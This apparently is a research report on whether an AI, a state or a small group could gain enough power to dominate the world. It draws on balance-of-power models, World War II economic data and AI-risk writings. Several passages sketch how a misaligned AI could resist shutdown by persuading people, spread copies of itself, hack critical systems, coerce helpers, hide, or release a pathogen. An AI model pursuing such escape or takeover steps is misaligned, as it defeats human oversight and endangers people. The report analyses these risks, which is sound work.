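# Whether an AI could overpower humanity and rival AI systems combined

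## What world domination by an AI would mean and who could oppose it

Research on the risks of advanced AI has long considered whether an AI system, or a group of people in control of one, might take over the world. Much of the discussion concerns how far the strongest actor could get ahead of its nearest competitor. But an actor can be far ahead of every competitor and still be weaker than all of them together. If one actor held 25% of world power and six others held 12.5% each, the strongest would be twice as powerful as any rival, but the six together would outweigh it three to one. In this report, "the leader" means the strongest actor, and "the combined opposition" means everyone the leader would have to overcome if they all resisted together.

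### What counts as domination

The usual term for a winning lead is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines an actor as having one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Mateusz's post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the leader's situation. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

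Other writers set the bar higher or lower. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the fears that powerful American AI might raise abroad, requires the leader to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, whereas Bostrom's wording does not mention permanence. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes the lower bar of a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He has in mind cases such as an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking over. Destroying humanity is easier than dominating it, and an AI that wiped out humanity and itself in the same attack would not have achieved domination.

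Discussions of a "win" often run together three outcomes: beating one rival, being safe from everyone, and ruling everyone.

Most talk of an AI race between the United States and China is about beating one rival. The leader with 25 units could expect to beat any one of the other six if the rest stayed out. Mateusz imagines a stronger United States that could win a war against the whole BRICS group of countries, which includes China, Russia and India, though with sizable losses. Mateusz does not count even that as decisive, because the winner could not impose its values on others without sacrificing more than it was willing to.

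*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton needs both powers, but an actor could have one without the other. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive any first strike is fairly safe from conquest, but it cannot tax people in other countries. An AI might even prefer safety without ruling others. Sotala notes that an AI that turns on its creators may only want room to act for itself and to withstand takeover attempts by other, more powerful AIs.

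Ruling everyone is harder, as examples from Mateusz show. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it failed in all three wars to get the political result it wanted. Iraq is the weakest of these cases, since the Americans did remove the government they set out to remove. The people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have only stone-age technology, yet they have driven off most attempts at contact. These examples mostly concern leaders who cared about losing their own people or killing others, or who had little to gain. They are weaker evidence about a leader willing to kill everyone who resisted, or one whose goals did not require living subjects. Rule also doesn't have to look like occupation. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people, could govern almost undetectably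 by enforcing a few background conditions.

### Who the leader might be

Whether the dominant power is human depends partly on whether the builders of a very capable AI can keep control of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds that this question divides two groups of experts who otherwise expect similar things. One group thinks the first actor to build superintelligence will gain enough power to neutralise its opponents easily, while the other thinks humanity will lose control of the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same point about international politics. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control might take that place instead.

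A state would start with the most advantages, including an army, tax revenue, territory, legal authority over the companies inside its borders, and possibly nuclear weapons. The usual candidate in the literature is the United States, which also has the most compute, the computing capacity used to train or run AI systems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Companies own much of this compute, so a government would first have to bring those companies into a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes such a project in the United States. It lists keeping a lead in AI and turning that lead into a decisive advantage over other actors as separate challenges.

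An AI company starts with its models, the people who built them, data centres and revenue. It has no army, and it operates under the law of a government that could seize what it owns. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, includes a rough estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion that followed, he added that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The leading AI companies are now far larger than Christiano's team. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts annual revenue at current rates at about $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. If we treat revenue as budget and ignore the growth of the world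 economy since 2014, the same calculation means that these companies would need to become 100 to 200 times more productive, which is still a very large jump but much less remote than the original figure.

A small group could also lead from inside a state or a company. Grace, following Bostrom, distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and the second group may be tiny. A few executives or officials would start with access to and authority over assets they don't own. Soldiers and engineers can refuse their orders, but AI could reduce that problem. Bostrom's chapter lists AI solutions to loyalty problems among the things that could widen a project's lead.

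A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those its developers or users intended, would legally own nothing. It would start with the computers it runs on, the access people have given it, and the ability to copy itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligent one could then spread copies over the internet, talk people out of switching it off, and break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could offer its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose. Armed forces are poorly prepared for such an opponent because defence planners think about human enemies, which *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls a blind spot in security doctrine. A less capable system would find each of these steps much harder.

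Finally, the leader might be a very large number of AI copies acting together. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. This estimate doesn't show whose side the agents would be on. Grace observes that all the instances of one AI could be worth more than the joint efforts of the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people would control different instances. This is the usual outcome with a new technology. Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity through sheer numbers therefore holds only if the copies share an aim and coordinate on it.

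### Power and the combined opposition

Power here means military, economic, technological and computing resources, and the skill to use them. Scholars of international relations use a similar list, without computing resources. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, names the economy and population as the main foundations of a state's military power. Kenneth Waltz and Stephen Walt, two leading theorists of how states choose sides, also include political qualities such as stability, competence and cohesion.

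These resources have no common unit, so the 25 units in the opening example are a simplification. Their relative value can also change. Christiano considered whether AI research capacity might suddenly become the most important resource. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90% of them by value without acquiring anything new. He thought this fairly unlikely, and dangerous mainly if the change was fast and took everyone else by surprise.

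The combined opposition has five main parts. Governments can seize property, cut off electricity and make rules that bind millions of people. Armies back governments with force. Firms run the chip factories, data centres and networks that any AI, including a hostile one, depends on. Populations can withhold their labour and make a conquered country ungovernable. Rival AI systems may be the only opponents able to work as fast as the leading AI.

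Who would oppose the leader depends on who the leader is. If it were the American state, its own army and many American firms would be on its side, at least at first, and most of the opposition would be foreign. A company or a small group would have to deal with its own government before anyone else's. A misaligned AI could face opposition from all of humanity, including the people who built it. In each case, the combined opposition is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who could resist would do so.

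Potential opponents of a strong or threatening power may balance against it or bandwagon with it, so their strength can't simply be added up. Balancing means resisting the power, either by building up one's own strength (internal balancing) or by allying with others (external balancing). Waltz described balancing as joining the weaker side, whereas Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, argues that states ally against whatever threatens them most, which need not be the strongest power. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening power. Walt defines it as aligning with the source of danger, while Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that many states do it willingly, for a share of the gains. Political scientists developed both terms to describe states, but a company or an AI system could do either.

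### The field in late 2026

No developer is far ahead at present, at least in public. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of model capability. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra jointly at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 points, closer to the frontier than Gemini had been since February. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, and two weeks later Parekh described OpenAI as level with Anthropic. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on its index between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The British government's AI institute had found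 a lag of four to seven months for the same skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public scores leave out the strongest systems, which developers are holding back from release. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what these models can do. The leader may therefore be further ahead than the index suggests, and outsiders cannot tell how much further.

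Researchers disagree about how much a lead of a few months is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that very advanced AI could give a decisive advantage over competitors who have today's AI, but perhaps not over those only slightly behind. They add that competitors can catch up by stealing a model, since current security cannot keep out a determined state. Amadori and colleagues trace the opposite view through several authors. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, any gap could widen by itself, and a few months might separate a human-level system from one far above it. Bostrom similarly reasons that a project that starts its rapid growth just after another could still be hopelessly behind when the first reaches superintelligence. The value of a short lead therefore depends on how fast capabilities are growing at the time.

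### Two ways to win

The leader, with 25 units of power, could win by becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. If the others kept their 75 units, it would have to more than triple its power, though writers disagree about whether it would need that much.

It could instead avoid facing everyone at once. Walt asks whether a would-be hegemon's potential victims will work together or whether it can keep them "isolated and weak". In the example, if four of the six rivals stood aside, the leader would meet the other two on equal terms. If two joined it, the sides would be level at 50 units each. If it could defeat its rivals one at a time and take over their power intact, it would hold 37.5 units after one victory and 62.5 after three, more than the remaining rivals combined. Real wars destroy much of what the winner hopes to seize, so these last two figures overstate the leader's gains.

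## Must a dominant AI be stronger than everyone else combined?

Some writers on AI think an actor could take over the world only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined (the combined-power requirement). Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had heard this view from several people, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. In his summary, the actor must therefore start out very large, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Growth that fast might happen if AI systems began rapidly improving themselves in one place, but on this view the improvement would more likely spread across many places.

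### What Christiano and Grace wrote

Christiano's own argument, in Grace's post on Bostrom's chapter, is mostly about small groups. He argues that unless a small group's technological lead is large enough to make up for its size, it will do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and larger groups will overtake it. Even in wartime, he expects coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. But he agrees with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage. He also thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because nobody had prepared for one.

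Grace observed that people who doubt that one project will dictate the future often specifically doubt that a project could become more capable than the whole world in less than a month. She found it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but hard to see how any small group inside the country could have. Neither of them says in that discussion that a leader must always be stronger than everyone else combined. That claim is Kokotajlo's summary of what he had heard.

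Kokotajlo thinks the requirement rests on a flawed model of how conquest works. His favourite counterexamples are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where small forces won with the help of many local allies. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, accepts the requirement but expects AI systems to meet it.

There is a similar dispute about research. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could pull ahead without innovating faster than all the others combined. In his model, each project can publish its innovations or keep them private, and it can use its own private ones plus everything public. Suppose the leading company makes ten innovations a year and keeps them private, while nine competitors make nine each and publish them all. The competitors together make 81 innovations to the leader's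 10, but after a year the leader can use 91 and each competitor can use only 81.

Hoarding works only while the competitors keep publishing. If they shared their work with each other but not with the leader, they would have 81 innovations to its ten. Kokotajlo replies that a coalition to share research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That reply becomes less persuasive as AI systems do more of the research. Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake, so his estimate of at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage deserves little weight, but the arithmetic of hoarding does not depend on that estimate.

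### The argument in four premises

For a conflict, the case for the requirement runs as follows:

1. Those whom the leader would dominate will resist.
2. They will resist together.
3. Their strengths add up.
4. The side with the larger total wins.

Each of the four premises is false in some cases. If all four were always true, nobody with less than half of all power could take over the world.

Some potential opponents will stay out of a fight against the leader because they have a lot to lose or expect somebody else to do the fighting. Others may expect to live well under the leader. If the leader were the American state, some governments might prefer its rule to the risks of a war against it. A misaligned AI would probably have fewer willing supporters, but it could pay people or threaten their families, and the people working for it might not know who was giving the orders.

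**Acting together.** *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office according to their power. Any one of them, or any two together, can start a conflict. In some cases, two fight while the third stays out. In others, two form an alliance even though both foresee that they will turn on each other after winning. The United States and China could therefore have reason to join forces against a misaligned AI even if each expected the other to betray it afterwards.

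Opponents may not need to act together. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He cites Jessica Taylor's argument, which divides the humans into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total. The argument fails if the AI has a good strategy that people cannot copy. For example, an AI could release a deadly pathogen without endangering itself, but no human group could gain much by doing the same. The argument also fails if the AI hides, because people won't compete in a contest they don't know about.

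**Adding up strengths.** Allies have different equipment, languages and chains of command. They keep secrets from each other, and some hold forces back in case the alliance breaks up. Yet rivalry inside an alliance can make it more likely to win, according to a formal model in Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*. In the model, rivalry makes members commit more resources to the fight and free-ride less. Weaker members commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones do, contrary to the economist Mancur Olson's well-known argument that small allies tend to leave the burden to big ones. But the result is about how much allies contribute, and armies that contribute generously can still hinder each other.

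A coalition can be stronger than its members' separate strengths added together. A country with chip factories and a country with spare electricity can build data centres that neither could build alone. But members can also share a weakness, such as reliance on the same AI model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a future with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its smartest one to three AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Suppose six allies each depend on an AI system with a 10% chance of failing under attack. The chance that all six fail together is one in a million if the systems fail independently, but one in ten if they are all copies of one model with the same flaw.

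Technology and skill can matter more than size. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi ones. It had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, all of which Iraq could understand. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. However, the coalition was also far richer than Iraq, so the war is not a case of a smaller power beating a larger one.

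Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to separate the effect of technology from the effect of size. He borrows the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead has about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have rated about 400 points above the entire world. Supply is the weak point in this example, because German tanks and aircraft might have run out of fuel and ammunition that the factories of 1910 could not replace. An AI with brilliant weapon designs but no factories would have a similar problem.

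A weaker side can also win by chance. Kokotajlo puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which by the Elo formula gives them a 15% chance of winning. This is a guess, but it seems right that the weaker side had some chance. Chance also helps decide who wins each conflict in Polborn and Polborn's model. Most governments would refuse to stake their existence on odds of 15%, but a misaligned AI might accept them. A commenter in Grace's reading group suggested that an AI with no aversion to risk might consider even odds of world domination or destruction worthwhile.

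An actor therefore does not always need more power than everyone else combined to dominate, but one with less than half of all power can do so only if some of the premises fail.

### How much of the opposition a leader would face

If the leader has 25% of world power and everyone else has 75%, the others must lose more than two-thirds of their combined strength before the leader is stronger. The strength of the coalition that fights is the 75% multiplied by the share of it that takes part and by how effective the allies are compared with a single actor of the same size. If 60% takes part at half effectiveness, the coalition has 75 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 22.5%, slightly less than the leader. The figures here and in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

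| Leader's share | Part of the rest that fights | Effectiveness | Coalition's strength | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% | Coalition |
| 25% | 60% | 100% | 45% | Coalition |
| 25% | 60% | 50% | 22.5% | Leader |
| 25% | 70% | 50% | 26.25% | Coalition |
| 25% | 60% | 60% | 27% | Coalition |
| 25% | 40% | 80% | 24% | Leader |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 24% | Coalition |

With a quarter of world power, the leader comes out ahead whenever the coalition's participation rate times its effectiveness is below one third. At half effectiveness, the coalition needs about 67% of the rest of the world's power to match the leader. At 60% participation, it needs an effectiveness of about 56%. The leader's advantage in the basic example is therefore fragile, and one medium-sized country joining the coalition could reverse it. The leader could make its position safer by recruiting.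 If a sixth of those who stayed out joined it, it would have 30% of world power against the coalition's effective 22.5%.

The calculation treats effectiveness as fixed, but it would probably rise during a long war as allies learned to work together. A leader with a fragile advantage would therefore want to win quickly.

The leader would also have to deal with those who stayed out. In the basic example they hold 30% of world power, more than the leader does. If the leader and the coalition destroyed each other's forces unit for unit, the leader would win with 2.5% of world power left, and the neutrals would have twelve times as much. Its real position could be much better, because wars usually end before one side has lost everything and the leader might capture factories and data centres. But it would still need the neutrals to give in or stay out.

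### Why ruling everyone might take more than half

The requirement could also be too low. An EA Forum post suggests that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could threaten. An actor with 51% of world power would not be that secure. Its opponents could avoid being ruled without defeating it, either by making its conquest fail or by inflicting losses too great for it to accept.

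Defenders often have an advantage, since they know the ground and can prepare it. An old military rule of thumb gives the attacker a need for three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. The rule is about single battles, and applying it to a whole war is a stretch, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect. To include it, multiply participation, effectiveness and the defenders' advantage together to get a number *k*. The leader then needs a share of world power greater than *k*/(1 + *k*):

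- If everyone resists at full effectiveness and defenders have no advantage, *k* is 1 and the leader needs more than 50%. This is the combined-power requirement.
- With 60% participation, half effectiveness and no advantage for defenders, *k* is 0.3 and the leader needs about 23%.
- If defenders in that divided world have a threefold advantage, *k* is 0.9 and the leader needs about 47%.
- If everyone resists at full effectiveness with a threefold advantage, *k* is 3 and the leader needs more than 75%.

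So the threshold could still be close to half if the opposition is divided but good at defence, though for reasons unrelated to the original argument.

Nuclear weapons don't fit this formula. Even a country with 2% of world power can deter an attack if a few of its weapons would survive a first strike, because a human leader would fear losing cities in retaliation. A misaligned AI would have no cities to protect, but retaliation could still threaten the power stations and data centres it would need until it could replace them.

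The leader also needs the right kind of power. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than such a firm was to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. He was replying to the commenter diegocaleiro, who thought the usual estimates of the power needed were too high. Diegocaleiro argued that a project able to overcome the armies of the northern hemisphere might not need half of the world economy. He compared it to the Italian mafia, which owns legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts the work of the rest.

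### A model in which half is the critical share

*System stability and the balance of power*, a chapter of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's book *The Balance of Power* (1989), analyses a world in which strengths do add up and the larger total always wins. Each state has some amount of a resource, which is also its military strength. Any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the others and divide what they own. States want as many resources as they can get, but they put survival first, and no higher authority enforces their agreements.

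A state with more than half of the total power can defeat all the others even if they unite, so every state has a reason to keep every other state, including its own allies, from passing half. If a state has exactly half, the others can match it by uniting but cannot beat it.

A state is essential if at least one winning coalition would stop winning without it. Suppose that four states have 100, 90, 80 and 30 units, so a coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units to win. Any two of the three larger states have enough, while the smallest state and any one other have at most 130. No coalition needs the smallest state, so nobody has a reason to protect it, and the others can divide it up. In the running example of a leader with 25 units and six rivals with 12.5 each, every state is essential. The leader and any three rivals have 62.5 units, and they would lose their majority if any one of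 the four left. The model thus predicts that all seven would survive.

A threatened essential state can protect itself by giving resources away. Take three states, A with 120 units, B with 100 and C with 80. Half of the total is 150, so any two can defeat the third. Suppose A and B threaten to divide up C. C can offer A 30 units, which would leave A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50.

A has good reason to accept. If it joined B in attacking C, it could end up with at most 150, because B would never agree to a division that gave A more than half and left B as the next victim. C's gift gets A the same 150 without a war.

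The new arrangement also lasts. B and C together have 150 units, which is not enough to defeat A. A would need an ally to attack anyone, but no ally would let it gain even one more unit, so A has no reason to attack.

C gives units to A rather than B because A is closer to half the total. C would have to give B 50 units to bring it to 150, but A needs only 30. If A and C threatened B, B could also save itself by giving A 30 units. If A were the target, it would have to give B 50.

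The smallest state in the earlier four-state example does not have this option, because even giving away all 30 of its units would not raise any other state to 150.

Niou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has system stability if no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. It has resource stability, which is stricter, if the distribution of wealth and power can change only through differences in economic growth. The three states with 120, 100 and 80 units have system stability but not resource stability, since C may have to give up part of its wealth to survive. After the gift, they have both.

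Other models also find that several independent states can survive without a world government. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, shows that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss. Three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense, and unequal power can be more stable than equal power. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, claim only that there is at least one world in which a balance of power protects every state, and they compare that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

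Growth is the complication that matters most for AI. Suppose that, after C's gift, A grows by 10% in a year and the other two by 5%. A then has 165 units against their combined 157.5 and can defeat them both. If B and C foresaw this, they would do better to withhold the gift and attack A while they still could. The book later adds growth, preventive war, the cost of war and geography to the model, and a threatened state would have to consider all of them before giving anything away. Bargaining may also fail for other reasons. *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that three states can go to war even under conditions in which two could always find an agreement that both preferred to fighting.

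Gifts to an AI leader would be especially risky. If a government gave chips to a misaligned AI, the AI could use them both to fight and to improve itself. The model also assumes a fixed total of resources, but some AI resources can be copied. A company that gives away a copy of its best AI system keeps the original, so the total grows. Finally, the states in the model always know who is close to holding half the total, whereas if developers keep their strongest systems private, a leader could pass that point before anyone else noticed.

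## How much of world power dominant states have held

No state has ever ruled the whole world, so we cannot tell from history how large a share of power that would take. But several states have dominated a large part of the world, and there are reasonable estimates of how much power the more recent ones had.

### Ways to measure a state's share

For early empires, researchers often have little to compare except territory. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017), in *Power and Size*, study five regional systems of states since the Bronze Age, mostly using Rein Taagepera's estimates of the area each empire controlled. They warn that a desert empire may be large but weak. They compare the area of the largest state in each region with David Wilkinson's seven-step ratings of how concentrated power was in that region, which he based on histories of battles and diplomacy. The two measures matched only loosely.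 Their correlation was about zero in ancient Egypt and highest in East Asia, at 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match.

For the last two centuries the usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) calculates shares of world GDP from the Maddison Project, a database of historical estimates. The shares depend on how currencies are converted. Market exchange rates are better for judging what a country can do abroad, while purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, is better for judging what its government can mobilise at home. China's economy had overtaken the American one by 2014 at purchasing power parity, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, but the United States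 is still ahead at market exchange rates. The Maddison figures for the United Kingdom leave out its empire, so Britain looks small in the century when it was strongest.

More seriously, GDP makes large, poor countries look stronger than they are, because people who produce barely enough to live on have little left to support an army. In Chase-Dunn and Zhai's figures, the American economy overtook Britain's in 1850 and China's only in 1888. China's economy must have been larger than Britain's between those years, yet British and French troops captured Beijing in 1860.

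The Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, is a broader measure that averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. But three of the six are counts of people, and steel output is a much poorer guide to military strength now than it was in 1940. The index has put China ahead of the United States since the 1990s, although the United States has spent far more on its armed forces.

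In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person, so that wealth counts as well as size. This reverses the ranking of China and Japan in 1938, a year into their war. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) puts China's GDP at $320.5 billion in 1990 prices and Japan's, without its colonies, at $169.4 billion. By GDP, China was 1.9 times as strong as Japan. But GDP per person was $778 in China and $2,356 in Japan, so by Beckley's measure Japan was 1.6 times as strong as China.

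Each measure helps explain part of the war's outcome. Japan won most of the battles and took the main coastal cities, and its greater wealth per person seems to have helped. But Harrison notes that China was too large for Japan to conquer entirely, and that the occupied part was too poor and rebellious to exploit properly.

Beckley's measure works badly for empires and coalitions. In 1938 the United Kingdom had a GDP of $284 billion and 47.5 million people. Including its dominions and colonies raises those figures to $683 billion and 531 million people but cuts its score by about half, because average income falls so much. Britain was surely not weaker for having an empire. The score can also fall when a rich country gains a poor ally, so the measure is little use for estimating the combined power of an opposing coalition. In *Correspondence*, Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) later debated how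 to measure power in international relations, and no single measure has won general acceptance.

### Seven cases

The table uses whichever measure is available for each case, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Those for Rome, the Mongols and Napoleonic France are rough.

| Power | Share at or near its height | What it could impose | What it could not impose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
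| Rome, 2nd century | Perhaps 20–25% of the world's people; the whole Mediterranean coast | Taxes and law around the Mediterranean | Lasting rule over Persia or most of Germany | Historians' population estimates, very rough |
| Mongol Empire, 13th century | About 16% of the world's land | Tribute and rulers from China to eastern Europe | Conquest of Japan or Egypt; lasting unity among its own princes | Area from Chase-Dunn and Zhai |
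| Napoleonic France, 1812 | About a quarter of Europe's people, perhaps two-fifths with satellite states; under a tenth of the world's | Rulers and borders across much of Europe | Defeat of Britain; secure control of Spain; Russian submission | Historians' population estimates, rough |
| British Empire, early 20th century | About 24% of the world's land and a quarter of its people | Command of the seas; rule over its colonies | Obedience from other great powers | Area from Chase-Dunn and Zhai; people from Harrison |
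| Germany and its allies, 1938 to 1942 | About 19% of world GDP in 1938; territory with 38% of it by 1942 | Occupation of most of Europe and much of East Asia | Surrender of Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States | Calculated from Harrison |
| United States, 1945 | 52% of the great powers' GDP; about a third of the world's | Occupation and new governments in Japan and western Germany | Soviet withdrawal from eastern Europe | Calculated from Harrison |
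| United States now | About 15% of world GDP by purchasing power; about 26% at market rates | Financial sanctions; military strikes almost anywhere | Compliance from China or Russia | International Monetary Fund estimates |

Harrison gives no world total, so the Axis percentages are shares of the combined prewar GDP of the two wartime coalitions and the main neutral countries, which was about $4,030 billion and covers nearly the whole world. The estimate that the United States produced a third of world output in 1945 assumes that countries outside the great powers produced as much as they had in 1938. The United States produced about half of the great powers' combined output at the end of the war, though people sometimes credit it with half of the world's, which is too high.

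Most of these shares include what each power had already conquered, so they are partly a result of domination. The share each power held before its conquests is more relevant to an AI trying to become dominant. Germany and Austria had only about 9% of world GDP in 1938, and Rome began as a single city.

### The Axis and the Allies

In 1938 the Axis powers (Germany, Italy and Japan) and their colonies had a GDP of about $750 billion. Britain, France, their allies and their empires had about $1,020 billion, 1.4 times as much, but much of that came from poor colonies. Excluding colonies, Britain and France produced $470 billion, less than the $686 billion produced by the three Axis powers and Austria. The United States, which had joined neither side, produced $800 billion, more than the whole Axis.

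By 1942 Germany and Japan had conquered many countries, and Finland, Hungary and Romania had joined the German side. The Axis controlled territory with a prewar GDP of $1,552 billion. The Allies had gained the United States and the Soviet Union but lost France, and their territory had a prewar GDP of $2,069 billion. This gave the Allies an advantage of 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China, which Harrison considers an ally of doubtful military value. Excluding China, the Axis held 47% of the two sides' combined GDP, close to the half that would have met the combined-power requirement among the countries at war.

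These figures value every territory at what it produced before the war. German and Japanese leaders made a similar assumption when they planned to take over their enemies' colonies intact, and it was badly wrong. French output in 1944 was half what it had been in 1938. Germany extracted 30 to 40% of what occupied France produced, which in 1942 would have been worth about a fifth to a quarter of French prewar GDP. It got much less from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe. Meanwhile, American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944. The Allied great powers actually outproduced the Axis great powers by 2.1 to 1 in 1942 and 3.1 to 1 in 1944.

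An AI that captured data centres might keep more of their value than Germany kept of occupied France's, because chips, unlike people, don't need food and can't join a resistance. It would still need people or robots to supply power and make repairs.

The Allies also could not use their full economic advantage until all of them were fighting. In the first half of 1941, Britain and its empire fought the European Axis almost alone. Britain without its empire produced $344 billion that year, while Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France produced $715 billion. The Allied great powers of 1942 already had twice the output of the Axis in 1941, but two of the largest stayed out of the war until Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June and Japan attacked the United States in December.

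Harrison thinks economic size mattered less than military skill until about the end of 1941. The Axis had surprise, speed and better soldiers, and he judges that German and Japanese forces would have beaten equal numbers of opponents throughout the war. The British and Americans built up a three-to-one advantage before taking them on, and Allied factories made five tanks for every Axis tank. The Allies may not have needed margins that large, but they clearly doubted that a small one would be enough. In terms of the earlier calculation, the Allied coalition was well below full effectiveness.

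The share of its economy that each country devoted to the war also mattered, especially where the two sides were close in size. The Soviet Union held out in 1942 although its GDP had fallen to $274 billion, against Germany's $417 billion. It put three-fifths of its national income into the war and received American and British aid. Italy never put in much more than a fifth. Harrison writes that Germany would have won on the eastern front if it had mobilised 60% of its economy and the Soviet Union only 30%. The exact percentage made less difference against the United States, because even a large share of the Japanese economy was small compared with the American one.

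He concludes that size decided the war once the Axis had failed to win quickly. It failed to do so because the British, Soviet and American governments were unexpectedly willing to fight on, and their armies were able to delay defeat while the factories caught up. The larger coalition won, which fits the combined-power requirement. But a side with about a third of the great powers' output came close enough to victory that the outcome was far from obvious in early 1942. A leader able to finish before its opponents mobilised might not have needed a larger share.

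### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States had the world's largest economy and was the only country with nuclear weapons. Grace's suggestion that it could have dominated the world with its first bombs is hard to reconcile with the size of its arsenal, which was much smaller than most people thought at the time. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists two weapons for 1945, nine for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. When President Truman learned the true number in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Defeating the Soviet Union was estimated to require about 400 weapons.

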